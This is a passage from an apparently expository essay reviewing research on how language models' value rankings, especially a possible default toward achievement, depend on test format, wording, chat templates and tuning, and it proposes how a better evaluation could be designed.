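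Most studies would next use a model to label each answer with the value it expresses. Han and colleagues had reason to distrust such labels. They showed people texts from two existing datasets and checked whether those who identified with a text held the value on its label. The label matched those people's values for only 5% of the texts in one dataset and 10% in the other.

They therefore recruited 681 people, who filled in a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and rated some of the answers on a six-point scale for similarity to their own thoughts. About 46 people rated each answer. An answer became an achievement item if people who scored high on achievement tended to identify with it (a correlation of at least 0.3, with p < 0.05), so nobody had to decide what the answer was about.

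The models rated the same answers on the same scale. For each value, the researchers averaged a model's ratings of the relevant items and subtracted its average for all items, so that rating every item highly would not raise its score.

Some of the links between answers and values are probably accidental. The researchers checked 5,200 correlations between 520 answers and ten values. In a group of 46 people, a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction arises by chance about 4% of the time, so roughly 220 would have reached that threshold even if the answers had nothing to do with values. The researchers found 549, so up to about 40% could be accidental. The same research group later estimated the links from four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, who tended to prefer answers that matched their own values (p = 0.001). This suggests that the links are informative overall,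 although the score for any single value includes some noise.

### Why care can lead the ratings and lose the dilemmas

The Reddit study's results differ from Value Portrait's partly because of its categories. Its "growth" category includes self-direction, which also scores high in Value Portrait, so the results roughly match there. They differ on care, and on whether achievement ranks above or below it.

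When rating answers, a model can also give top marks both to one that praises loyalty and to one that praises ambition, whereas a dilemma makes it choose between the two values. A model could consistently endorse loyalty and still advise someone to drop a friend who lies and borrows money.

Each value's score also comes from a different set of answers. Suppose one of the achievement items advises a man to skip his sister's birthday to impress his boss. A model might rate it low because it is unkind, without valuing success any less. This is the reverse of the problem with the caring options in the Reddit dilemmas, because here a value can score low due to other features of the answers that express it. The participants' own ratings could show how serious this is, since a low score would be little evidence about models if people disliked the same answers just as much. But the ranking of the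 44 models doesn't include that comparison.

When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence deeply. Accidental links between answers and values could produce the same result, which is a reason to be cautious about what the scores mean.

Value Portrait is good evidence that models don't rank achievement first in every format. Achievement came in the bottom three. If models had a strong disposition towards it, they should have agreed with at least some of the answers that ambitious people liked, and it should have ranked higher. The paper is weaker evidence about advice, because a model can agree with an answer it wouldn't give.

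### What models endorse and what they are likely to write

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested that difference with the same 520 answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce a given answer without asking its opinion. For each value v, they computed

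score(v) = average over questions of [average of log P(answer | question)]

where the inner average covers only the answers linked to v. A value scores high if the model is relatively likely to write the answers that people with that value identify with.

They compared the resulting rankings with those from two Schwartz questionnaires, using eight models whose probabilities can be inspected. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two questionnaires agreed at 0.74 on average. The ranking by probability agreed with them at only 0.31 and 0.28. Its agreement with the longer questionnaire ranged from 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B to −0.08 for Qwen3-30B.

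In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism ranked lower by the probabilities than on the longer questionnaire. Achievement did not shift in a consistent direction, so no simple correction would turn a questionnaire score for achievement into a prediction of what a model will write.

Song and colleagues also checked whether items for the same value give similar results, as they should if the items reflect a disposition. On the longer questionnaire, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. It explained only about 4% of the variation in the probabilities that models would write each answer, no more than expected by chance. A model that was likely to write one achievement answer was not noticeably more likely to write the others.

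Accidental links can't fully account for this, because the same items showed some structure in people's ratings (8%, against 2% by chance). But an answer's probability depends on its length and phrasing as well as its values, and these could hide a modest preference for achievement. The rankings still differed after correcting for length. The answers also came from GPT-4o rather than from the models themselves. When the researchers mixed each set of five with ten of the model's own answers, the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of fifteen. This suggests that GPT-4o's answers were plausible for the models to write, but not the most likely.

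Answers to the questionnaires may look more coherent because models can tell what the questionnaires measure. Song and colleagues asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given value. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.7 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the advice answers. The researchers then disguised the questionnaire items, for example by changing "is talkative" in a personality test to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. Answers to the personality test became much less coherent. Answers to the values questionnaire lost less coherence, and did so in only five of the eight models (p = 0.078), so the explanation is less certain for that questionnaire.

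Training seems to strengthen this effect. Four pairs of models were compared, each with one model trained to follow instructions and one not. The trained models answered the original values questionnaire more coherently, with the share of variation explained rising from 42% to 61%, but on the disguised version it stayed at 45%. A model may therefore play down achievement on a questionnaire partly because it recognises the subject and has learned what sounds modest. So the middling rank for achievement that Hyland and colleagues found with a questionnaire is weak evidence about the advice a model gives.

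### When the model has to pick a side

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested the same ten models in three ways. The models first completed a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. They then responded to scenarios in which two values clashed, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a value. In the third condition, the models had to make an immediate, binding choice.

The table shows how many models moved up and how many moved down on each value, with the average change in brackets where the researchers report it. The changes are in points on a six-point scale, relative to the other values.

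| Value | From questionnaire to conflict | From conflict to binding choice |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | evenly split | up in 9 (+0.39) |
| Benevolence | up in 10 (+0.64) | no clear direction |
| Security | evenly split | up in 10 (+0.58) |
| Self-direction | up in 8 (+0.65) | down in 7 |
| Power | down in 9 (−0.38) | no clear direction |

Moving from abstract statements to concrete conflicts had no consistent effect on achievement. Achievement ranked seventh of ten values in GPT-5.2 and eighth in Qwen3-Max, the two models for which the researchers give a full ranking without any special instruction. Only the binding choice raised achievement in nearly every model.

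The experiment can't show whether the forced choice or the emergency raised achievement, because the prompt introduced both together. In the prompt, delay would lead to systemic failure and compromise was ruled out. A model might favour achievement in an emergency because someone has to get things done. The researchers also tried milder and harsher versions on Qwen3-Max and found a similar pattern of changes (an average correlation of 0.84), but they varied the urgency and the constraint together. Forced choice therefore may not explain why achievement beat care in the Reddit dilemmas, which required a choice without any such emergency.

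Achievement's rank also depends on which values it is compared with. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues took their conflicts from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so they compared achievement only with benevolence and universalism. People tend to rank both above achievement, and a test that compared it with tradition or pleasure might have ranked it higher.

They also asked the models to criticise each value. All ten readily criticised achievement but still defended self-direction and universalism to some degree. If models treated accomplishment as the measure of a successful life, we would expect them to criticise achievement less readily. But a model can criticise a value on request and still favour it at other times, so this is only modest evidence against an achievement default.

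Chetvergov and colleagues' results for GLM-4.7 showed that achievement doesn't always rank lower in open answers than in other formats. The effect of the format seems to depend on the model and the scenarios, so an evaluator can't assume that a given format always overstates or understates a model's preference for achievement.

### What happens when "it depends" is an option

A forced choice can also produce a ranking where the model has hardly any preference. Earlier research had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparisons for eleven countries with a five-point scale that included "no preference". GPT-4o chose that option every time. On a four-point scale without that option, the model again ranked the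 countries.

The same could easily happen with achievement and care. Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas between them. When it is free to abstain, it says "it depends" 80 times, chooses achievement 14 times and care 6 times. Three evaluators could report this invented model as follows:

- Achievement wins 70% of the dilemmas in which the model takes a side (14 of 20).
- Achievement wins 54% if the model has to choose every time and splits the other 80 evenly.
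- The model prefers achievement in 14% of all the dilemmas.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such options matter across 24 models. The researchers had each model compare 16 values in the abstract, then face 3,000 dilemmas, and checked whether the two rankings matched. The values, such as truthfulness and privacy, came from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results concern the method and not achievement itself.

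When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. With those answers left out, the stated ranking predicted the forced choices in the dilemmas better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because those models took a side too rarely to produce a reliable ranking.

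One interpretation is that models have a few firm preferences, which forced choice hides among many arbitrary ones. If so, a small lead for achievement in a forced-choice test could come mostly from arbitrary choices. There are still good reasons to force a choice. Developers may train models to sound balanced, and "it depends" can be a way of avoiding the question. Someone who asks whether to take a job in another city often wants a recommendation, and small leanings add up over millions of conversations.

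Both formats therefore measure something useful. But if a model abstains in most dilemmas and leans towards achievement only when forced to choose, "weak preference" is a more accurate description than "value". An evaluator can tell the difference only by letting the model abstain and counting how often it does.

### Answers that change with the layout

Presenting the same options differently can change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research, then reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for an answer's full text instead of its label. These format changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of average human answers across countries. An evaluator could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a cultural difference.

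They found similar problems in a more realistic task, where models judged cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to suit different cultural values. One of the dimensions, Geert Hofstede's masculinity versus femininity, comes close to achievement because it contrasts competition and success with modesty and care. The models' preferences on this dimension did not change significantly when the rating scale had more points, or when the model played a job applicant instead of a hiring manager. They did change when the model had to explain its rating (p < 0.001), though the effect was about a third as large as for long-term orientation. The connection to achievement is loose, because GPT-4o was told to write in a "masculine" or "feminine" tone and may have taken the words literally.

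Some models don't even repeat their own answers. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, put the same questions to four small models ten times each. The table shows the share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once:

| Model | 40-item values questionnaire | Choice between two actions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
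| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

The questionnaire offered six possible answers and the scenarios only two, so answers could vary more on the questionnaire, which Du and colleagues think explains some of the difference. A model can also repeat the same answer for reasons unrelated to its values. Mistral-7B never changed its questionnaire answers when the prompt was identical, but after small changes to the prompt it kept its original answer only about a fifth of the time. Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever action came second, so it would have appeared to favour ambition if the ambitious action had always come second.

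These models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent. In the Reddit study, reversing the options rarely changed the choice. Evaluators often average over several layouts, as Han and colleagues did with six prompts. Averaging removes a bias towards the second option, but it can hide instability. If achievement ranks second in one layout and ninth in another, the average rank of 5.5 matches neither ranking, and it would be a mistake to call it a disposition.

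### Everyday tasks with people for comparison

A model's priorities can also show in tasks that never mention values. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* compared six older models, which completed each everyday task 100 times, with 100 people in the United States, who completed it once. Achievement was not among the seven values the researchers set out to study, but three tasks involved choosing between work and other parts of life.

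In one scenario, the user has to introduce a businessperson receiving an alumni award and wants to mention five of ten accomplishments. Seven concern business, such as raising revenue by 35%. The other three are competitive surfing, volunteering at a homeless shelter and donating to a place of worship. No model chose any of those three, while 68% of the people included at least one. The models left out the donation whether it went to a church, a mosque, a temple or a synagogue.

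The models seem to favour achievement by default here, and the comparison with people makes this evidence more convincing than most. The occasion favours business, and 32% of the people also chose only business accomplishments, compared with about 8% expected if they had picked five at random. But most people still included something besides work, and the models never did. The mix of questions can't explain that difference, though the models' tendency could still be limited to professional occasions.

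The other two tasks gave the opposite result. When sorting eight emails by urgency, the models gave high priority to an invitation to catch up over coffee 15% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. People never gave non-work emails high priority. In 50-word summaries of a marketing applicant's strengths, most models included the applicant's volunteering at an animal rescue more often than people did.

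If the models were disposed to put work first, they should have moved the coffee invitation down the list and cut the volunteering. A simpler explanation for the summaries is that models try to keep every point in a text, while people cut what seems irrelevant to the job. The introduction might have a similar explanation, since models may treat numbers as a sign of importance and five of the business accomplishments contain impressive percentages, but the researchers didn't test that.

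Arunasalam and colleagues point out that participants could probably tell that many tasks had an ethical side, so they may also have made more admirable choices than they usually would. That could have raised the 68% figure for the introduction, but it can't explain why the same people put work emails first.

### Does a ranking predict answers to new questions?

If a model has a disposition, its value ranking should help predict what it will do next. The largest set of material for testing this comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. They took the values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests in which two of these values conflict. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, which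 sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

Twelve models answered, and judging models scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). On more than 220,000 of the requests, at least two models differed meaningfully. Where the models differed most, OpenAI's models tended to favour "efficiency and resource optimization", Claude models "ethical responsibility", and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok "emotional depth". For "business effectiveness" and "personal growth and wellbeing", individual models differed, with no clear pattern by company.

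The researchers concentrated on requests that divided the models, because they wanted to find gaps in the written guidelines that developers train models to follow. An achievement default shared by all the models would therefore not show up here, just as it would not in Anthropic's comparison of Claude models, though for a different reason. Most of the judges in this study were Claude models.

Tim, a researcher who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, used 43,960 of these requests to rank the values of individual models. The method is the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the basis of some chess ratings. Each value gets a strength θ, and the probability that value A wins against value B is

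P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If two values have equal strengths, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" −0.02, which gives dramatic craft an 85% chance. For Grok-4, the strengths were 3.69 and −3.41, so dramatic craft is almost certain to win. Many of the requests nudge the model towards one of the two values, so Tim added a term to account for this.

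Tim tested whether the rankings could predict winners by fitting them to 90% of the requests and predicting the winners in the remaining 10%, repeating this with 50 random splits. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

So a value ranking describes some models well and others poorly. Knowing that achievement ranks high would help little in predicting the next answer from GPT-4o or o3, but it would help much more with Grok-4, at least on questions of the same kind.

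A value ranking can predict a model's answers accurately even if those answers don't come from preferring one value over another. In one request, a volunteer asks how police recover deleted files in a child-abuse case, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical advice, and its answer scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. Legal justice presumably wins this comparison, although both scores are on the side of the scale that indicates opposition to the value. A model that consistently refuses such requests would be easy to predict, but its ranking would partly reflect its rules about refusal. This probably matters less for achievement, since few questions about promotions lead to a refusal.

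Some of the top-ranked values sound like achievement. GPT-4.1-mini ranked "customer service orientation", "service mindset" and "success with clients" highly. The first two describe how to treat customers, and only the third is a goal that might count as success. There are also more than 3,000 values, and each appears in only about 27 of the requests on average, so the rank of any single value is uncertain.

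Tim then tried a different format, in which an automated auditor held longer conversations with the four models whose rankings had looked most reliable. The models favoured the value with the higher strength more often than chance would predict, though less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini, whose strengths were closer together. This is encouraging evidence that some preferences hold when the format changes. But the test covered only 20 pairs of values, chosen because the ranking predicted large differences, and Tim describes the work as an interim note.

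The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a value's strength is the same in every context, which is disputed for achievement. Randomly splitting the questions into one set to fit the ranking and another to check it doesn't test this assumption, because both sets contain the same kinds of question. If a language model favoured achievement only in questions about careers, its ranking could still score well, because both sets would include career questions.

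## What do models write about when the prompt names no topic?

If questions about careers can produce an apparent achievement default, one remedy is to leave the subject out. A topic-neutral prompt names no subject, so the user's topic can't explain what the model writes about. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave such prompts to 16 models and collected 256,000 pieces of text. They wrote 36 prompts, six in each of these styles:

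- conversational openings, such as "Actually,"
- reasoning openings, such as "Let's think step by step."
- statements, such as "I want to talk about something."
- questions, such as "Shall we explore something?"
- academic openings, such as "This study analyzes"
- punctuation alone, such as a question mark.

All 16 models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Kwon and Zou could therefore leave out the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Without it, a model continues the text it is given, so "Actually," might become a blog post, a scene from a novel or an exam paper. Each model wrote 16,000 texts. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, labelled every text with a broad category and a narrower one.

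### Code, fiction, sermons and exam questions

The four families of models wrote about noticeably different things:

| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics together | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | religion (4.6%, the highest of the four) |
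| Llama | 5 | lowest of the four | literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) |

These differences don't seem to depend on the labelling model. Claude Opus 4.5 and a Gemini model relabelled about an eighth of the texts. They and the original labelling model all gave the same category 63% of the time, and each put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts under programming or mathematics.

Achievement hardly appears in the results. Kwon and Zou divide business and eleven other fields into subcategories, but they don't give an overall share for business in their discussion. For Llama, it can't be more than 9.1%, which was the share for literature, the largest category. They don't discuss careers or self-help as categories.

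The models may still have written about them. The labelling instructions specified a broad discipline, with physics, cooking and philosophy as examples. An article about job interviews would probably be labelled business, and one about building confidence psychology, so some of Llama's 7.6% for psychology may be self-help. Kwon and Zou published all the texts, so another researcher could search them for advice about success without running the models again.

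### Why a favourite topic is not a value

GPT-OSS's 27.1% for programming does not show that the model thinks productivity makes a life good, because code such as a sorting algorithm contains no claim about how to live. A model that ranked friendship above accomplishment could write the same code unprompted. Similarly, DeepSeek's models leaned towards Fortran, a language from the 1950s, when they wrote about programming, but this does not show that they think people should learn it.

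A topic preference is a tendency to write about a subject, and training data can explain it without reference to values. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's exam questions reflect many such questions in its training. They offer a similar explanation for mathematics and programming, which were among the top five categories in every model family. Some of Llama's texts repeated links to social media accounts, and the links in at least one of these texts led to real people's pages.

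Topic labels also leave out what a text says about its subject. A story about a banker who quits to keep goats could be labelled as business, although its moral is that ambition isn't worth it. Even a text that openly recommends something may be written in someone else's voice. One of DeepSeek's religious texts quotes the New Testament and encourages readers to do good works, but the model may only have been continuing a sermon, much as Claude expresses devotion when a user asks for a prayer.

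GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any family, but Kwon and Zou say that it doesn't necessarily do worse on legal tests. They explain that a specific question can bring out knowledge that a bare "Actually," does not. This is plausible, but they give no scores, so the example is weak on its own.

The same could be true of values. A model might almost never mention careers after a topic-neutral prompt but still recommend taking a promotion whenever a user asks about one.

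An experiment by Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, bears more directly on achievement, because the models could choose what to do as well as what to write about. Six models from 2025 each had three runs of ten rounds. They kept a memory between rounds and were told they could do what they wanted. The model set itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, including all six by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. In one of these, o3 started with the behaviour of ants, invented a variation on a known algorithm, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature in all three of its runs.

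GPT-5 and o3 seem to default to producing things, and Szeider attributes this to training that favours completing tasks. But the instructions also described the model as built for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, which makes a project more likely than idleness. The experiment also doesn't show what a model would advise a person to do with a free month, which may differ from what the model does when it has no task.

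### Prompts without a topic can still steer the answer

To check whether the results depended on particular prompts, Kwon and Zou repeatedly split the 36 prompts into random halves, each with three prompts of every style. The halves differed by only 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical topics) to 1 (completely different topics).

The style of the prompt made more difference. When prompts were conversational openings, reasoning openings or punctuation, mathematics and programming ranked near the top, while academic openings led more often to medicine and biology. This makes sense because "The findings demonstrate" sounds like a line from a medical paper. Comparing the random halves couldn't reveal this effect because both contained the same mix of styles.

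The overall topic shares therefore depend on the mix of opening styles, just as a model's rate of achievement answers depends on the mix of topics. An evaluator who used only academic openings would report a larger share of text about medicine for the same models.

None of the 36 prompts sounds like the beginning of a self-help book. "Here's what I wish I'd known at twenty:" doesn't name a topic either, but it would probably lead to much more advice about success. An evaluator could therefore make a model appear to favour achievement by default, even with prompts that pass a strict check for neutral topics.

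Even the language of a prompt can affect what models write. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered the same open request for a single word in 44 languages. The usual answer was "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic, but "cat" in Japanese and Polish.

The required format can have a similar effect. According to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Claude Fable never named "carpenter" as an occupation in ordinary chat, but named it 90% of the time when it had to answer in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

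### A model without its chat template is not the assistant people use

With the chat template in place, models often respond to Kwon and Zou's prompts with a question about what the user wants. After "Let's think step by step.", for example, the question may be about what the user would like to think through. This is mildly informative about achievement, because the model hasn't supplied a goal. It hasn't shown an achievement default at that point, though it might later in the conversation.

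The template also affects requests that models can carry out immediately. Kwon and Zou had 14 models each write 50 metaphors about time. With the template, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found the same effect in five small models trained to follow instructions. Across nine tasks, including stories, travel recommendations and everyday questions, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it. Plain labels for the user and assistant also made answers less varied, even without the template's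 special markers.

If the template can shift a model's writing from a broad range of news to mostly science, it might also change how often the model brings up accomplishment. A model might favour achievement only when it writes as an assistant, and Kwon and Zou's method would then miss the tendency. The tendency could also appear only in the blog posts and business articles that a model writes without the template, which most users would never see.

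Together AI, where Kwon and Zou work, published a summary of the study, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), which describes the method as a glimpse of the model before alignment and prompting take over. But all 16 models had already been through some form of alignment, the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, and leaving out the template can't undo that. Some of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase. The repetition included stock assistant phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" in about 27% of these texts from GPT-OSS and 28% of those from Qwen.

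Some evidence suggests that a model without its template resembles its earlier version. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) examined the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which developers had trained further to answer requests. When the tuned model read web pages without the template, it mostly represented its own uncertainty in much the same way as the base model. When it wrote as the assistant, those representations changed direction.

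The model was also far more certain about the next token, a word or part of a word, when it wrote as the assistant than when it read web pages. Its typical uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about six equally likely options to effectively one. Kwon and Zou's models wrote their own text without a template, so they match neither condition exactly and are probably somewhere between a base model and an assistant.

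### Instruction-tuned models settle on fewer topics

G. and Lindsey also tested prompts that leave the choice of topic partly open. They wrote eight, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from a base model and 50 from its instruction-tuned version, 800 in all. For all eight prompts, the tuned model chose its most common topic more often than the base model chose its own, and it named fewer different topics overall.

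Each of these prompts names a field, so they are not topic-neutral in the sense used here, and none concerns goals or success. The narrowing also occurs beyond foods and sports. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) sorted a small model's answers to 120 open-ended prompts into groups of similar answers. For the typical prompt, the largest group held 38% of the base model's answers and 97% of the tuned model's.

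Much of this change seems to come from the training stage where a model learns to imitate example answers. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave each of 105 chat models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", then tested several models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the chat models' most popular answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after the model had learned from example answers, and to only 57% after two later stages. Part of the jump reflects a base model learning to answer questions at all.

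Tuning often reinforces a preference that the base model already has. Parikh compared the chat models' top answers, about six for each prompt. The base models gave the highest probability to the most popular of these answers in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Tuning could turn a small initial lean towards achievement into a nearly uniform answer. A hypothetical base model might describe a good life in terms of accomplishment 40% of the time, relationships 35% and health 25%. After tuning, it might give the accomplishment answer 95% of the time. An evaluator who asked the tuned model even fifty times would see what looked like a very strong preference, although accomplishment had started only 5 points ahead. A slightly different wording of the question might have put relationships ahead instead, and the tuned model would then have appeared to favour them just as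 strongly.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that tuned models can describe a range of answers that they fail to reproduce when asked repeatedly. A model that always answers "accomplishment" may therefore still be able to explain that many people would say "family".

When asked to name a virtue, the models in Parikh's study answered "honesty" most often, but only 23% of the time. This prompt was the closest in the study to a question about values, and its leading answer had the lowest share among the categories Parikh lists. Across all the prompts, the leading answer typically took 58%. This is slight evidence against the idea that models share a default of favouring achievement, although a model can name a virtue without considering it the most important one.

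### Does tuning push answers towards achievement?

A model can write about fewer topics without moving towards achievement, so the direction of the change has to be measured separately. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured it in *Narrowing the Horizon* for solutions to climate change and to poverty and homelessness. They put 64 wordings of each question to base and tuned models from eight families, 50 times each, and counted which solutions came up.

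For poverty, tuned models were more likely to propose teaching people new skills, the solution most closely related to growth and achievement. Their odds of mentioning it were about 11 times those of the base models. For example, if a base model mentioned new skills in 5% of its answers, the tuned model would do so in about 37%. But the odds of mentioning a universal basic income, which people receive whether or not they work, rose even more, about 27-fold. Tuned models proposed reforms affecting landlords much less often than base models did.

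These results don't support the simple claim that tuning makes models favour individual effort. The poverty test also can't isolate the effect of tuning, because Peter and colleagues compared small base models with much larger tuned ones. In the climate test, they separated the effect of tuning from that of model size. Tuning shifted the answers towards renewable energy and away from social and economic change, and larger models shifted further towards renewable energy.

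### When accomplishment comes up uninvited

Topic-neutral prompts are most useful for testing whether a model brings up accomplishment when the user hasn't mentioned it. If a model responded to "I want to talk about something." by urging the user to set ambitious goals, the user's topic could not explain the response. Such responses would be better evidence that the model favours achievement by default than any number of answers to questions about promotions, particularly if they appeared with the chat template and across several styles of prompt.

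To count texts that favour achievement, an evaluator would have to label whether each one treats accomplishment as the measure of success, since a topic label such as "business" doesn't record this. The count would also need a human baseline, because people who can talk about anything often talk about their jobs. Kwon and Zou did not collect human responses to their prompts.

Outputs that don't mention accomplishment are harder to interpret. A model may continue "Actually," with a geometry problem, or an assistant may ask what the user wants to discuss. Neither output shows what the model would say makes a life successful, because the prompt gave it no reason to address the subject. Finding out which goals a model prioritises requires a question about success that doesn't suggest an answer.

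## How can a test separate the effect of the questions from the model's own tendency?

It may be impossible to write a question about success that suggests no answer. A test can still separate the model's own tendency from the effect of the questions if it varies topic and wording independently and asks people the same questions. No known study has done this for achievement, but researchers have developed most of the necessary methods for other purposes.

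### Define the claim

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) argues that many AI evaluations lack rigour because evaluators don't clearly state what they are testing before they begin. The question "Does the model favour achievement?" is too vague to test. A better claim is "When a question isn't about work and states no goal, the model recommends accomplishment more often than people do." It specifies the questions, the behaviour and the comparison, and could turn out to be false.

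The claim should also specify whether it covers only the questions in the test or all questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, sets out methods for analysing test scores. The news site ExecutiveGov explains that the paper distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from estimated performance on a wider population of similar ones. A claim about a model's disposition concerns the wider population, because a disposition has to affect answers to new questions too.

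### Take the topics from real requests

Evaluators who invent topics tend to write about whatever occupies them, which may well be their careers. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which measured political slant in models' writing, avoided this problem by taking its issues from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers collected the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations and removed those that were in other languages or obviously irrelevant, such as requests about code. GPT-4 judged 32,100 of the remaining messages to be about political issues. Software grouped these by similarity into 396 clusters. The researchers discarded spam and other unsuitable clusters, then took one issue from each of the remaining 212.

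The phrasing came from users too. Graduate students went through 8,700 requests for help with writing and replaced each issue with a placeholder. They removed words that took a side but kept everything else, including typos such as "poeem". This produced 3,916 different templates. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining the templates with these versions gave almost 2.5 million prompts, of which the researchers used 636,000 to test eight models from 2024.

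The three versions showed what the models did by default and how far a request could move them. With neutral wording, each model took a single stance (for, against or balanced, with degrees in between) in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. With one-sided wording, GPT-4o-mini consistently took the requested side on 167 issues for the positive version and 197 for the negative one. The more positive its default answers were, the less often it wrote a wholly negative one on request (a correlation of −0.65).

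A test for achievement could start from requests for personal guidance instead of political issues, but the templates wouldn't transfer as easily. "Write a blog about" suits any issue, but "How do I get ahead in" suits a career much better than a bereavement. Evaluators would have to write some questions by hand for each topic and check with readers that they sound natural.

### Ask about each topic in three ways

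Each topic needs a goal-laden wording, which assumes that the user wants to accomplish something, a care-laden wording, which assumes that the user wants to look after people or be close to them, and a neutral wording, which tries to assume neither. For example:

| Topic | Goal-laden | Neutral | Care-laden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two job offers | "How do I work out which job will get me furthest?" | "How should I choose between two job offers?" | "How do I work out which job will be best for my family?" |
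| An operation | "How can I stay productive while I recover?" | "What should I do with the six weeks I need to recover?" | "How can I stay close to my friends while I recover?" |
| Old friends | "What goals should I set for my friendships this year?" | "What should I do about friends I've lost touch with?" | "How can I be there for friends I've lost touch with?" |
| A whole life | "What makes a person successful?" | "What makes a life go well?" | "What makes a person loving?" |

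The goal-laden questions work through presupposition, meaning they take something for granted. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that particular words or grammatical structures trigger presuppositions. "How can I stay productive while I recover?" takes for granted that someone recovering from an operation should be producing something. To recommend sleep, a model has to challenge the question or call sleep productive.

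The word "goals" presupposes less. A user's goal might be to phone an old friend every Sunday, which has more to do with care than achievement. But the question still presupposes that friendship needs targets, and an answer full of targets can seem to favour achievement whatever the targets are.

"Successful" is the hardest of the three because it has a narrow and a broad meaning. Business Insider's *This Is How Americans Define Success* quotes the narrow one from Merriam-Webster, "the fact of getting or achieving wealth, respect, or fame". People seem to use a broader one for themselves. Reinhart and Ritter, in *Americans' Perceptions of Success in the U.S*, report that fewer than 10% of Americans define their own success by status or comparison with others, but that they largely believe other Americans do. A model that answers "What makes a person successful?" with money and recognition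 may therefore be describing what people think society admires. The same model might answer "What would make my life a success?" differently.

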